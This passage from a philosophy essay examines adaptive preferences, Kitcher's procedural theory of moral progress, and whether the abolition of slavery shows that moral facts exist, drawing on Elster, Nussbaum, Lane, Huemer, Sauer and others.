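Elster introduced the term in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thinks the fox's desires come to match what he can get because of a drive working "behind his back". A Stoic or a Buddhist may also stop wanting what he can't have, but he does it deliberately. Elster uses the fable to argue against utilitarians who want to satisfy people's preferences, whatever they are. If people could adapt to anything, any policy would satisfy them, and their satisfaction would give us no reason to choose one policy over another.

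Elster's test doesn't depend on a view about whether women should be doctors. It works fairly well for Marta, if her ambition faded without her noticing after she learned that no woman could study. But Greta never wanted to be a doctor, so she had no ambition to lose. Her upbringing may have shaped her before she could want anything else, but that is also true of her taste in food. Tomas may be more like the fox than the Stoic. People often get over a loss without deciding to, and if his longing to perform faded that way, he fails the test along with Marta.

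The test can also be too lenient. Suppose a third sister still wants to study medicine, finds the longing painful and trains herself out of it over several years. She passes because she did it deliberately, although hers is perhaps the saddest case of the three. Colburn, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), notes that David Zimmerman had a similar worry about Elster's view.

Colburn tries to repair the test. He argues that adaptive preferences undermine a person's autonomy because they come from covert influence, meaning that she cannot be aware of what explains them. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew that he thought so only because they were out of reach. Tomas can say openly that he came to love teaching because he could no longer perform, and still love it just as much. But Marta may also be able to say that she stopped wanting to be a doctor because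 she knew it was impossible, and that she is glad she did. If so, the influence on her wasn't covert.

Some even more permissive philosophers think many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that we should ask whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. Tomas passes this test easily, but so do both sisters if reflection leaves them as content as before. This is a version of the own-standards reply, and it at least takes the sisters seriously. But it is hard to say how much reflection is enough. If they consider only what they already know, they may endorse almost anything they grew up with. Requiring them to know what every alternative would be like brings back the problem of the first kisses.

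Martha Nussbaum instead relies on a list of central capabilities, things that every person should have a real chance to do or be. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she admits that the list includes things many women have not wanted. On her approach, it doesn't matter that Marta once wanted to be a doctor and Greta never did, because the town denies both of them an education and property. Tomas's love of teaching raises no concern, because nobody has to be a concert violinist to live a decent life. Greta could still keep house if the town gave her a choice, since the list requires only that people have the opportunity to do other things.

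In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences as those that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions unfavourable to it, and that we believe people might be persuaded to change after scrutinising them and living in better conditions. She denies that they have to be irrational or unconscious. Accepting that one may own nothing probably qualifies, since a widow without property may go hungry, but not wanting to be a doctor probably doesn't, since plenty of people flourish without practising medicine. Khader can therefore criticise some of what the sisters accept and leave the rest for them to decide. She can also approve of Tomas's new preference without asking whether he noticed it forming.

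Khader's third condition gives the sisters some say, but it is hard to know when they have had that say. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer subordination after receiving small loans meant to empower them. This doesn't refute Khader, because a loan improves only some of a woman's conditions. But if we can always reply that her conditions aren't good enough yet, no preference she keeps will count as evidence that we were wrong about her.

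Nussbaum and Khader distinguish the sisters from Tomas better than Elster does, but only by relying on a view of what people need to live well. That view needn't be realist. Still, the sisters reject part of it, so someone who wants to avoid overruling them might look for a procedure in which they take part.

### Kitcher's ideal conversation

Kitcher's *A method for moral progress* (2022) describes moral progress as "progress from rather than progress to". People make it by overcoming their current problems, without knowing where they will end up. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he thinks our ancestors invented morality because their sympathy for one another was limited. He rejects the view that progress consists in finding moral truths that don't depend on our minds, which he calls the "Discovery View".

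In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher calls his method democratic contractualism. It centres on an ideal conversation that has to meet three conditions:

- Everyone whom the matter might affect takes part, or someone represents their perspective.
- The participants have the best available information.
- They treat one another with sympathy and as equals.

Suppose that in the next town a midwife named Lotte *does* complain that she can't train as a doctor. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists the principles for handling such a complaint. Lotte's resentment is enough to make the rule a possible moral problem. Her complaint is urgent if well-informed people who represent the town's different perspectives and sympathise with her would put it among those that most need attention. If it is urgent, the town considers proposals, such as letting women train. A proposal is justified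 if people with a stake in the old arrangement or the new one would endorse the change in an ideal conversation. Finally, the change is *progress* if people would retain it through an indefinitely long series of justified resolutions. Letting women into medicine would therefore not be progress if some later conversation of the right kind would bar them again.

History has rarely gone like this. Kellogg quotes a commentator on Kitcher's lectures who says much moral progress has been a history of power, not of conversation. When officials in St. Louis refused to register Virginia Minor to vote in 1872, she appealed to the Supreme Court, and its nine justices, all men, ruled against her. Kitcher thinks progress was slower than it needed to be because people didn't use his method. His definition of progress depends only on what an ideal conversation *would* retain, so women's suffrage can count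 as progress even though women had to fight for it. But this makes his procedure less like gambling, where Rawls said the players must actually have placed the bets. For Kitcher, it seems to be enough that people would have agreed if they had talked.

The conditions on the conversation may also include more moral commitments than they seem to. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, sees a tension between including everyone and requiring the participants to be virtuous. A man who despises women has a stake in whether they may become doctors, but he won't treat Lotte as an equal. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, objects to the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's account of progress as a way of learning to solve problems, because the Nazi officials at the Wannsee Conference also used what they had learned to solve a problem, namely how to murder millions of people. Kitcher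 can exclude that conference because the victims had no voice in it, but he does so by requiring that everyone affected count equally, which is a moral commitment. Fuerstein, in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, similarly suspects that the idea of progress may depend on core liberal commitments.

Kitcher answers that he learned the conditions from history. Lane (2023), in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, sets out how this would work. We take the changes we are surest were progress, such as the abolition of slavery and the women's movement, and look for common features in how people brought them about. There may be none. Even if there are some, we have to choose which changes to study before we know the procedure, and we seem to choose them by their content. Sauer makes this point about falling infant mortality, which we call progress because we think it is bad when children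 die young. Marta's neighbours might choose different examples. If women once traded in the town's market, her neighbours may count the end of that practice as one of the town's great improvements and learn their procedure from it.

Lane's partial reply is that earlier rounds of the procedure may have produced our confidence in these examples, which we now treat as settled and build on. That could explain why we are so sure about abolition. But Marta's neighbours could say the same about their market, so they and we would still have to decide whose history contains the right procedure.

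### When nobody complains

Kitcher distinguishes two kinds of moral problem. In problems of exclusion, oppressed people complain and others ignore them. In problems of false consciousness, a society holds that some ideals of the self, or ideas of what sort of person to be, suit one group but not another. Some people in the second, oppressed group could benefit from pursuing those ideals, but at least some of them accept the society's judgement and don't complain. In the extreme case everyone accepts it, as in Marta's town. The men there could invite Marta to an ideal conversation and listen with real sympathy, and she would tell them she is happy as she is.

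Kitcher's remedy is that societies should periodically review such restrictions even when nobody has challenged them. Lane interprets Kitcher as a pure proceduralist about moral progress, who holds that a change is progress solely because the right procedure produced it. Lane then asks how a pure proceduralist could explain a duty to review anything that nobody has complained about.

The answer depends on what is false about false consciousness. Lane traces the phrase to an 1893 letter in which Friedrich Engels said that a thinker may not know the real motives behind his own thinking. Marta's neighbours may believe that the restriction is natural or inevitable, or mistake the interests of men for the interests of the whole town. They may also hold a belief that makes itself true. If they take girls out of school because they think women can't understand medicine, they will never meet a woman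 who does. If Marta's contentment depends on such errors, she is like the man with the dishonest newspaper. Kitcher requires the participants in an ideal conversation to be well informed, so the conversation ought to correct all of these errors, but someone still has to start it.

But perhaps Marta knows all this and still thinks medicine is no life for a woman. Her view can then be criticised only for its origin, since for generations the men of the town decided what women should want and the women deferred to them. Lane replies that a bad origin doesn't show that a value would fail later scrutiny. Srinivasan (2019) discusses Xenophanes, who traced Greek theology to people's narcissistic wish to make gods in their own image. That origin doesn't entail that the Greeks' beliefs about their gods were false. Likewise, Marta may say that she would have reached the same view in complete freedom,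 and she may be right.

A realist could argue that a process like the town's was very unlikely to lead Marta to the moral truth. A pure proceduralist can't say this, because she doesn't think there is a moral truth that the right procedure could miss. She might instead say that people in better conditions would condemn how the town raised Marta. They probably would, but Lane points out that condemning the cause of a value is different from condemning the value. That is why we could object to the cult and still let Elsa keep her love of jazz.

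Lane also considers Allen Buchanan's argument that people who defer too much to authority risk doing harm. The argument fits Marta's town well, and anyone with an independent idea of harm can use it. But for a pure proceduralist, the right result is whatever a proper conversation produces, so she can't warn the town that Marta's outlook might lead such a conversation to the wrong result.

If Lane has interpreted Kitcher correctly, Kitcher therefore faces a dilemma. He can accept that where nobody complains, there is no duty to make moral progress, and perhaps nothing would count as progress. Or he can appeal to a standard outside the procedure, such as the principle that women should have as wide a choice of lives as men. The conversation would then be a way of meeting that standard, and he would no longer be a pure proceduralist.

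Lane thinks the proceduralist could reasonably drop the duty. People almost always learn that something is morally wrong from someone who tells them. If some women in the past objected and nobody listened, that was exclusion, which Kitcher's procedure can handle. Lane thinks that where nobody could imagine any other life, we diagnose false consciousness only with hindsight.

This is fairly convincing about blame, since we may not want to blame anyone for failing to train a woman doctor if nobody in the town has ever imagined one. But we wanted to know whether Marta's values were distorted, and they could be even if everyone is blameless. Dropping the duty also gives an odd result when we compare the two towns. Suppose Lotte's town keeps girls at school until fifteen, which is why Lotte knows enough to want more. Her town then has a moral problem and Marta's doesn't, although Marta's is more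 restrictive. If Lotte's town started taking girls out of school at ten, the complaints might stop within a generation, and the moral problem would disappear with them.

Kitcher may have a better defence of periodic review than Lane allows. Suppose Lotte wins her case. She and the other new doctors might then complain about how long it took anyone to notice the problem, and propose regular reviews so that their daughters don't wait as long. An ideal conversation could easily endorse this, and the duty to hold reviews would then come from the procedure itself. But it would apply only to a society that had already been through something like Lotte's complaint. It also wouldn't settle what the reviewers should conclude. If they ask Marta whether the rule confines her and she says no, they still have to decide whether to believe her.

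Kitcher favours societies in which people can test different ways of living and compare the results with an open mind. The town might let a few girls study and later ask whether they would go back. If they all said no, that would be some evidence, but studying would have changed what they value. Suppose that in a third town, where women have always practised medicine, they give it up after a religious revival and would also refuse to go back. If well-informed and sympathetic conversations endorsed both changes, and nobody complained afterwards, Kitcher's definition seems to count both as progress. He accepts that societies can make progress along different paths, but it is harder to accept that two towns can both make progress by making opposite changes.

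In a real town, the women's silence may not mean acceptance. Each woman may keep quiet because she thinks the others wouldn't support her, and Sauer notes that problems of collective action often trap people in oppressive societies. If Marta mentioned her childhood ambition while washing clothes with six other women, she might find that three of them once had it too. Consciousness raising works roughly like this, with people comparing their experiences and coming to see their society differently. In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, Haslanger (2020) argues that under certain conditions it gives them a justified claim against others. She also argues that where ideology has shaped what people think, including a wide range of them and taking what they say at face value isn't enough.

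A pure proceduralist can act on Marta's complaint once she makes it. But Haslanger warns that some practices only appear to raise consciousness, and Marta's husband may say that the other women talked her out of a life she loved. To answer him, we have to tell insight from brainwashing, which the altruist couldn't do with the novel.

### Why the results should matter

Lane's second challenge to pure proceduralists is about why a change matters morally. Alphabetising a bookshelf doesn't matter enough to be moral progress, while ending slavery clearly does. If the right procedure is all that makes a change moral progress, then the procedure also has to explain this difference.

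Perhaps a fair procedure can detect distorted values by starting from a need. Kitcher thinks early humans kept running into trouble when they began to live in larger groups, because their altruism was limited. They invented morality to reduce the trouble. Each solution caused new problems, so they also needed a method for dealing with those. Our altruism is still limited and we still have to live together, so the method still matters.

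Lane replies that "trouble" is ambiguous. It might mean that conflict is unpleasant and harmful, in which case moral progress helps people get what they want. But when we try to do the right thing, we don't usually think of ourselves as reducing conflict, and if being good is only getting along, then our ordinary moral thinking is mistaken. The trouble might instead be that people don't care enough about one another. But then Kitcher has assumed from the beginning that they ought to care more, rather than deriving this from the procedure.

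How we judge Marta's case depends on which purpose we give morality. Her town is peaceful, so if morality is for avoiding conflict, teaching women to want less has worked at least as well as giving them more would have. If it is for responding to other people's needs, we can say that the town has failed her, but only if we count a wider choice of lives as something she needs even though she doesn't want it, which brings us back to Nussbaum and Khader.

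Kitcher also holds that a life goes well when a person autonomously chooses her own plan for it, the plan aims in large part at helping others to flourish, and it has some success. Marta helps her neighbours and does it well, but we may doubt that she chose her life autonomously. If the conversation aims at lives that meet these criteria, however, it is no longer a pure procedure. Lane therefore takes the criteria to be part of the procedure's own rules. He then asks why it should be morally good, and not just in their interests, for people to carry out their chosen plans.

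Kitcher could answer that moral truth is whatever remains stable in the long run when people follow the right method, so the method can't leave us all in error. Lane agrees that we *could* think of moral truth this way, but asks why we should. He quotes Buchanan and Russell Powell's remark that it always makes sense to ask whether coping with failures of altruism is all we should ultimately care about morally. That doesn't settle the matter, because a question can make sense even when the answer is yes, as when people asked whether water was H₂O. But chemists had evidence that it was, whereas Kitcher's evidence comes from historical cases that we chose because we already thought they mattered.

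Lane remains optimistic that some other version of pure proceduralism could succeed. He is particularly interested in joint projects such as money and marriage, which exist because enough of us take part in the practices that create them. Perhaps moral facts are similar, and we create new ones through conversations like Kitcher's. Morality would then matter because we can't make sense of ourselves without it, whatever our ancestors invented it for. Lane connects this with Richard Rorty's suggestion that the feminist movement was "helping to create women rather than attempting to describe them more accurately".

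On this account, a reformer who arrived in Marta's town would be offering the women a new way to describe their lives, not discovering a wrong that nobody had noticed. If the women accepted that description through the right kind of conversation, it would *become* true that the restriction wrongs them. Lane therefore doesn't have to say that Marta's present outlook is false.

But the town already has a joint project, in which everyone treats medicine as men's work. That project has created facts too, since a woman there really can't own a house, just as a banknote really is money. Lane can say that the reformer's facts would come from a better procedure, but we would then have to ask again why that procedure matters. It can't matter only because it helps people make sense of their lives, since the town's way of life does that for Marta.

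Suppose the town does change, and Marta's granddaughter becomes a doctor. She says that the town wronged her grandmother. Lane can explain why she thinks so. Once a change has become a standard example of progress, people can't help thinking that it was obligatory even before anyone demanded it. This may well be how the granddaughter came to her view, but as Lane himself argued about Marta, we can't tell from a view's origin whether it is right.

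## The abolition of slavery: whether moral progress needs moral facts

Marta's granddaughter thinks her town's values have improved, and nearly everyone thinks the same of the countries that gave up slavery. Aristotle described the just acquisition of slaves as a kind of hunting or war. Anyone who wrote that today would horrify most readers, and slavery is now illegal in every country. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), lists several philosophers who think abolition was so obviously progress that nobody needs to argue that it was.

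If values can improve this much, perhaps there are moral facts that they have moved closer to. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), states the argument in its simplest form:

1. There is moral progress.
2. Moral progress requires moral facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

Moral facts are supposed to hold regardless of what anyone thinks. Sauer accepts step 1 and denies step 2. He notes that "requires" is ambiguous. It may mean only that we need moral facts to make sense of calling a change an improvement, whatever caused it. This is close to C. S. Lewis's argument, which by itself didn't show that the standard we need exists. It may also mean that moral facts help to cause progress. If they do, we have much the same reason to believe in them as in anything else that explains events.

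### Conversion

Sauer also discusses an argument about individuals. A man who has made a fortune from fraud comes to see that fraud is wrong. He would rather have gone on making money, and no reasoning from what he already wanted led him to change. It feels to him as though something outside him forced the change, and some realists suggest that moral facts forced it.

The feeling may be misleading. Sauer quotes Bruce Waller, who traces his belief that causing needless suffering is wrong to seeing *Bambi* at an impressionable age, and thinks he would happily eat meat if he had seen *Rambo* instead. On his account, the belief came from something outside him that isn't a moral fact.

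People also convert to worse values. The abolitionist's son may have dreaded the arguments for slavery and still felt forced to accept them. If that feeling is evidence of a moral fact, he has evidence that slavery is just. A realist could reply that moral facts explain only conversions for the better, but she must first know which conversions are for the better before she can use the argument.

### Whether the injustice of slavery helped to end it

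A more ambitious argument, which starts from history, is a reply to Sharon Street. In 2006 Street argued that natural selection has deeply shaped our moral attitudes. For example, most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and ancestors who thought so probably left more descendants. Suppose there are moral truths independent of our minds. If natural selection was unrelated to those truths, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our attitudes matched them. If it was related, our ancestors must have reproduced more successfully because they could detect moral truths. Street thinks this second explanation is poor science, because we can explain the same attitudes just by how they led people to behave. She concludes that, either way, realists can't explain how we know the moral truths they believe in.

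Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, replies that natural selection can't explain how much our values have changed. The values that have spread are broadly liberal: moral equality, respect for the dignity of the individual, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. Abolition is only part of his evidence. In what he calls primitive societies, other people caused an estimated 10–30% of deaths. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a real democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Attitudes have changed too. In 1804 the American vice president killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks, which would be unthinkable today.

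Huemer argues that evolutionary explanations of liberal values face a problem in each of three cases. If these values help people reproduce, it is hard to see why they took so long to appear. If they don't, natural selection can't explain why they spread. If they have only recently begun to help, the change was still too fast for natural selection to explain, since there was no sudden drop in the number of children racists had in the 1960s.

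Huemer thinks cultural and economic explanations can each account for only some of the moral changes. If countries gave up slavery as they industrialised because it suited farming better than industry, that wouldn't explain why women got the vote or why war came to seem less glorious. We would need a separate explanation for each, and it would be a coincidence that all the changes fit one coherent moral outlook. Huemer prefers to say that countries abolished slavery because it was unjust, though he doesn't think injustice is itself a causal force. As Sauer summarises the mechanism, some people are less biased than their contemporaries and see that a practice is arbitrary. They tend to have more influence than others, so their society gradually becomes less biased too.

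The changes are no coincidence if a single non-moral cause produced them all. Sauer cites Jeroen Hopster and Nathan Cofnas for explanations of this kind, based on economic growth, socialisation and the need to solve problems of cooperation. He favours Joseph Henrich's theory that the medieval church broke up Europe's tight kinship groups by restricting whom people could marry. People then had to deal more with strangers, and became more analytical and more willing to cooperate outside the family. This shift could affect attitudes to slavery, war and voting together, and Henrich explains it without mentioning moral facts. But some of the countries whose kinship groups the church had broken up went on to run the Atlantic slave trade for centuries, so Henrich's theory can't be the whole explanation either.

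Sauer also asks why the change came so late if reasoning caused it, since people have long been able to reason. Huemer can reply that moral knowledge may take centuries to accumulate, as scientific knowledge did. But the biologists who discovered germs had microscopes that earlier doctors lacked, and it is less clear what the abolitionists had that Aristotle lacked. *The dynamics of moral progress* uses abolition as its example and argues that the main cause was a change in the social, economic and epistemic conditions in which people made moral judgments. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) is even more sceptical, arguing that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress.

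My main doubt is whether the concept of "bias" can separate growth from other change. Huemer's examples of apparent evolutionary bias include the idea that one's own children are more important than other people. By that standard, a parent who came to care no more about their children than about strangers would have overcome a bias, but most of us would call that change a loss. We need a view about which differences between people matter to say that favouring one's race is a bias and favouring one's children isn't.

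Sauer's more surprising objection is that societies never converged, because they agreed on the basic values all along. Oliver Curry and his colleagues found in records of 60 societies that people judged cooperative behaviour, such as helping kin and dividing things fairly, to be morally good in 99.9% of cases. Sauer adds that realists should have expected disagreement, since most people disagree with physicists about physics. Huemer also expects early disagreement but, unlike Sauer, thinks that we find it.

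Even if Sauer is right, we can't learn much about slavery from this agreement. Aristotle and an abolitionist could both value fairness and property and still disagree about whether a person can *be* property. Sauer would probably trace that disagreement to false beliefs about enslaved people. Often he would be right, but Roman masters who bought educated Greeks to teach their sons can't have thought those Greeks incapable of learning.

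### Moral facts that cause nothing and moral facts that do

Huemer is a non-naturalist. He thinks moral facts have no causal powers, and that we know some of them by rational intuition, much as we know mathematics. Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, uses moral progress against this view. He calls his argument a "contingentist challenge", and it extends Street's from natural selection to every unreliable influence on our attitudes, including culture and psychology:

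1. Contingent influences shape our moral attitudes to a significant extent.
2. These influences either are or aren't related to the non-naturalist's moral facts.
3. If they aren't, they have almost certainly led us away from those facts.
4. If they are, they tend to give us knowledge of those facts, but no good explanation of moral progress is likely to say so.
5. So we don't know the non-naturalist's moral facts.
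6. If we don't know them, non-naturalism is false.

This avoids Huemer's point about speed, because culture can change within a generation. Leffler supports step 4 by arguing that explanations that rely on inert moral facts and rational intuitions are worse than more scientific ones. He grants that culture also distorts our beliefs about ordinary things. Someone may grow up believing that the howling at midnight is a ghost, but she can go outside and find that it is the wind. We can't check a moral intuition against a moral fact this way if moral facts have no effects.

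A non-naturalist might object to step 1. Leffler calls an influence contingent if it may affect our attitudes without reliably connecting them to the moral facts. Huemer could accept that culture shaped the abolitionists but deny that its influence was contingent in this sense, because a culture of open argument might be a reliable guide to those facts. Leffler would then ask how an argument could be sensitive to something that has no effects. This is a fair question, though mathematicians face a similar one.

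Leffler's argument doesn't affect other kinds of realism. In *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress* (2019), Luco identifies moral facts with natural facts about what impartially promotes well-being among people who face a social dilemma. Such facts can easily have effects. Slavery made enslaved people miserable, so they ran away, rebelled and told others what had happened to them, and their testimony helped turn people against it. If the injustice of slavery consists partly in that misery, "because it was unjust" can be an ordinary causal explanation of its abolition.

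I think this is the best version of the argument from progress, but an anti-realist can accept nearly all of it. She agrees that slavery caused misery and that misery caused revolts, and denies only that these are moral facts regardless of what anyone thinks. On Luco's account, regress would presumably be a change that serves well-being less impartially, as when a country takes rights away from a minority. A slaveholder could accept every fact about the minority's well-being and still ask why he should be impartial. I think he should be, but impartiality is a substantive value, and the history of abolition doesn't show that it is correct independently of what we think.

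### Progress without moral facts

Several philosophers who reject realism try to define progress in other terms. Any definition has to allow for regress, because otherwise every change would count as progress.

Catherine Wilson compares moral progress with progress in science. Sauer explains that she treats a moral claim as a conjecture, tied to many other beliefs, which people may come to ratify as they ratified the theory that oxygen explains combustion. Once they ratify it, they can say it was always true, even when nobody believed it. For example, she thinks we can say it was always wrong for Roman fathers to kill their infants. People adopt a better view because it fits the evidence and is more coherent than its rivals, and Wilson thinks we can tell a convincing story of such a change in only one direction. Regress would be losing a view that people had adopted in this way.

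Much of the case for slavery rested on claims about the abilities of enslaved people that nobody who knew the evidence could defend, so learning the evidence could only weaken that case. But the abolitionist's son could say that he overcame sentimentality and learned how economies work. We reject his account partly because we give great weight to what slavery does to the enslaved. Sauer objects that scientists can say oxygen always explained combustion because there are facts about oxygen, and it isn't clear what plays the role of those facts for Wilson. A quasi-realist might answer that "it was always wrong" is another moral judgement, but Wilson would then be relying on our values rather than on the analogy with science.

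Amanda Roth defines progress as solving problems. According to Sauer, she thinks we have a problem when our beliefs, our values and our experience of living don't fit together, and that we may revise any of them to solve it. But planters had a problem when enslaved people kept escaping, and a law that forced northerners to return them was a solution of a sort. Sauer's example is a government that ends teenage pregnancy by sterilising all minors. Roth replies that a real solution mustn't create more serious problems, and that what counts as a solution depends on background values. Regress is then presumably a change that leaves people with worse problems than before. This is sensible, but people have to consult their own values to judge which problems are worse, as the planters would have done.

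Arruda argues in *The Varieties of Moral Improvement* (2016) that constructivists need an account of progress as much as realists do. On her view, progress for constructivists has to mean that people become, or aspire to become, better moral agents. People must be able to find out the moral facts, even if those facts depend on us, and to act because of the right kind of moral judgement. Suppose a country frees its slaves only because machines have become cheaper, and the former owners despise the freed people as much as before. Many lives are better, but on Arruda's account the owners have hardly improved. If the owners later came to respect the freed people and then lost that respect, that would be regress even if no law changed.

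Arruda compares the constructivist theories of Street, Korsgaard and Carla Bagnoli, and concludes that only Bagnoli's, which is based on practical reason, can fully explain moral improvement. Street's has trouble because the coherent Caligula already met his own standards, so he could not improve by them. Bagnoli's theory requires agents to be able to justify their principles to other rational people. A slave owner would probably fail to justify slavery to the people he enslaved, but he might offer his reasons only to other owners. If the theory forbids this, it already includes the idea that he owes everyone a justification. That idea may be part of reasoning well, as Kantians think, but it is also much of what the abolitionists were trying to establish.

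Sauer doesn't avoid substantive values either. He says progressive changes track *legitimate* human interests, and a planter's interest in unpaid labour evidently isn't one of them. In *Trust the Process* (2025), he argues that picking out cases of progress by what changed isn't inherently objectionable. This seems right to me. An anti-realist can judge abolition by its content, as Abigail judged her brother. It is better to make that judgement openly than to leave it implicit in words like "problem" or "reason".

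### What realism would add

If realism is true, it is a fact that abolition was growth, and it would still be a fact if the slaveholders had won and taught everyone to approve of slavery. A quasi-realist can say those words too, but as we saw with Silas, only a realist can add that her whole outlook might be mistaken in a way her own standards could not correct.

Accepting realism doesn't enable people to tell whether this has happened to them. Huemer quotes a passage in Exodus that spares a master punishment for beating a slave if the slave gets up after a day or two. A planter who took this as the word of God could be as firm a realist as any abolitionist. The two would disagree about what the moral fact about slavery was, even though both believed there was one.

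In a reply to a reader of his essay on idealized values, Carlsmith considers three possibilities: there are independent facts about value that everyone would accept after ideal reflection, there are such facts but some people would miss them however well they reflected, or idealizing subjectivism is true. He once thought that we should do the same thing in each case, reflect as well as we can, because even people who can't reach the facts that way have nothing better to try. He now doubts that "reflect as well as you can" describes a definite procedure, for the same reasons that the egoist novel was so hard to judge.

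Realism would help more if reflection were guaranteed to lead everyone to the moral facts. The heir and the abolitionist's son would then eventually agree, and whichever had to change his mind would know that he had been wrong. They would still have to decide how to act before then. Street's argument also gives us a reason to doubt the guarantee. If natural selection shaped the attitudes we start from without regard to moral facts, it is hard to see why reflecting on those attitudes should lead us to the facts. Leffler gives the example of an egoist who also thinks it good to give to charity at his own expense. He could make his views more coherent by giving up the belief about charity.

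A realist doesn't have to accept constructivism, as Street does, and someone who accepts Luco's theory can at least investigate whether a policy makes people better off. But for a non-naturalist, realism seems to deepen the worry about corruption without offering a new way to detect it.

The Blog of the APA describes Nicholas Smyth's attempt to find a test of moral progress that doesn't assume which values are correct. Surveys of almost 100 countries show that support for freedom of choice, equality of opportunity and tolerance is higher where people have more material security, education and access to information. These are good conditions for learning mathematics or science, so Smyth thinks they are more likely than poverty and ignorance to produce sound moral judgements.

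This is some evidence, at least for anyone who thinks that moral judgement resembles other kinds of thinking. The argument treats good conditions like a court's rules of evidence. But such conditions didn't reliably produce good values in the past. Huemer points out, in another context, that wealthy and secure aristocrats were typically not at all liberal and oppressed everyone else. Smyth could reply that they had little contact with the lives of the people below them. That may well be true, but it adds contact as a further condition, which appeals to us partly because we think those people's lives matter.

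### Progress and the passage of time

One objection to calling abolition progress is that we may do so only because it led to us. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky answers readers who made this objection to an earlier essay. They said that future people will judge us harshly, as we judge the past, and that none of this shows improvement. Karnofsky replies that by progress he means changes that the reader counts as progress, because they get closer to an objective truth, result from better knowledge and reasoning, or have some other good reason behind them, and not just whatever changes come next. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think after learning and reflecting more. He calls this "quasi-realism", though it is closer to idealizing subjectivism than to Blackburn's view.

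The objection has some force against arguments from long trends. *Whither Moral Progress?* raises the possibility that we look at the differences between past and present values, see them shrinking steadily, and mistake this for improvement. A simple model shows how easily it could happen. Let $v_t$ be a society's values in generation $t$, as a point in a space with one dimension for each moral question. In every generation the point takes a random step, with no preferred direction and an average squared length of $\sigma^2$. If we now live in generation $T$, the expected squared distance between the values of generation $t$ and ours is

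$$E\,\lVert v_T-v_t\rVert^2=\sigma^2\,(T-t)$$

If $\sigma=1$, the typical distance from our values is about 5 for people 25 generations ago, 2 for people four generations ago and 1 for our parents. Values therefore seem to have been moving towards ours, although every step was random. People in any other generation would see the same movement towards their own values.

Random drift alone can't explain abolition. If two societies start with the same values and drift independently, the expected squared distance between their values after $T$ generations is $2\sigma^2T$, so they should grow further apart. Instead, countries all over the world have given up slavery, and Huemer is right that this needs an explanation. But trade, conquest and imitation could also lead societies to share values, whether good or bad.

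Southern planters in the 1850s often defended slavery more confidently than their grandfathers had. If they had asked themselves Karnofsky's question, many would have counted their society's loss of its old doubts as progress. A realist and an anti-realist would both tell them they were wrong, though only the realist would say they were wrong about a fact. To explain why the planters were wrong, both would have to talk about what slavery did to enslaved people.
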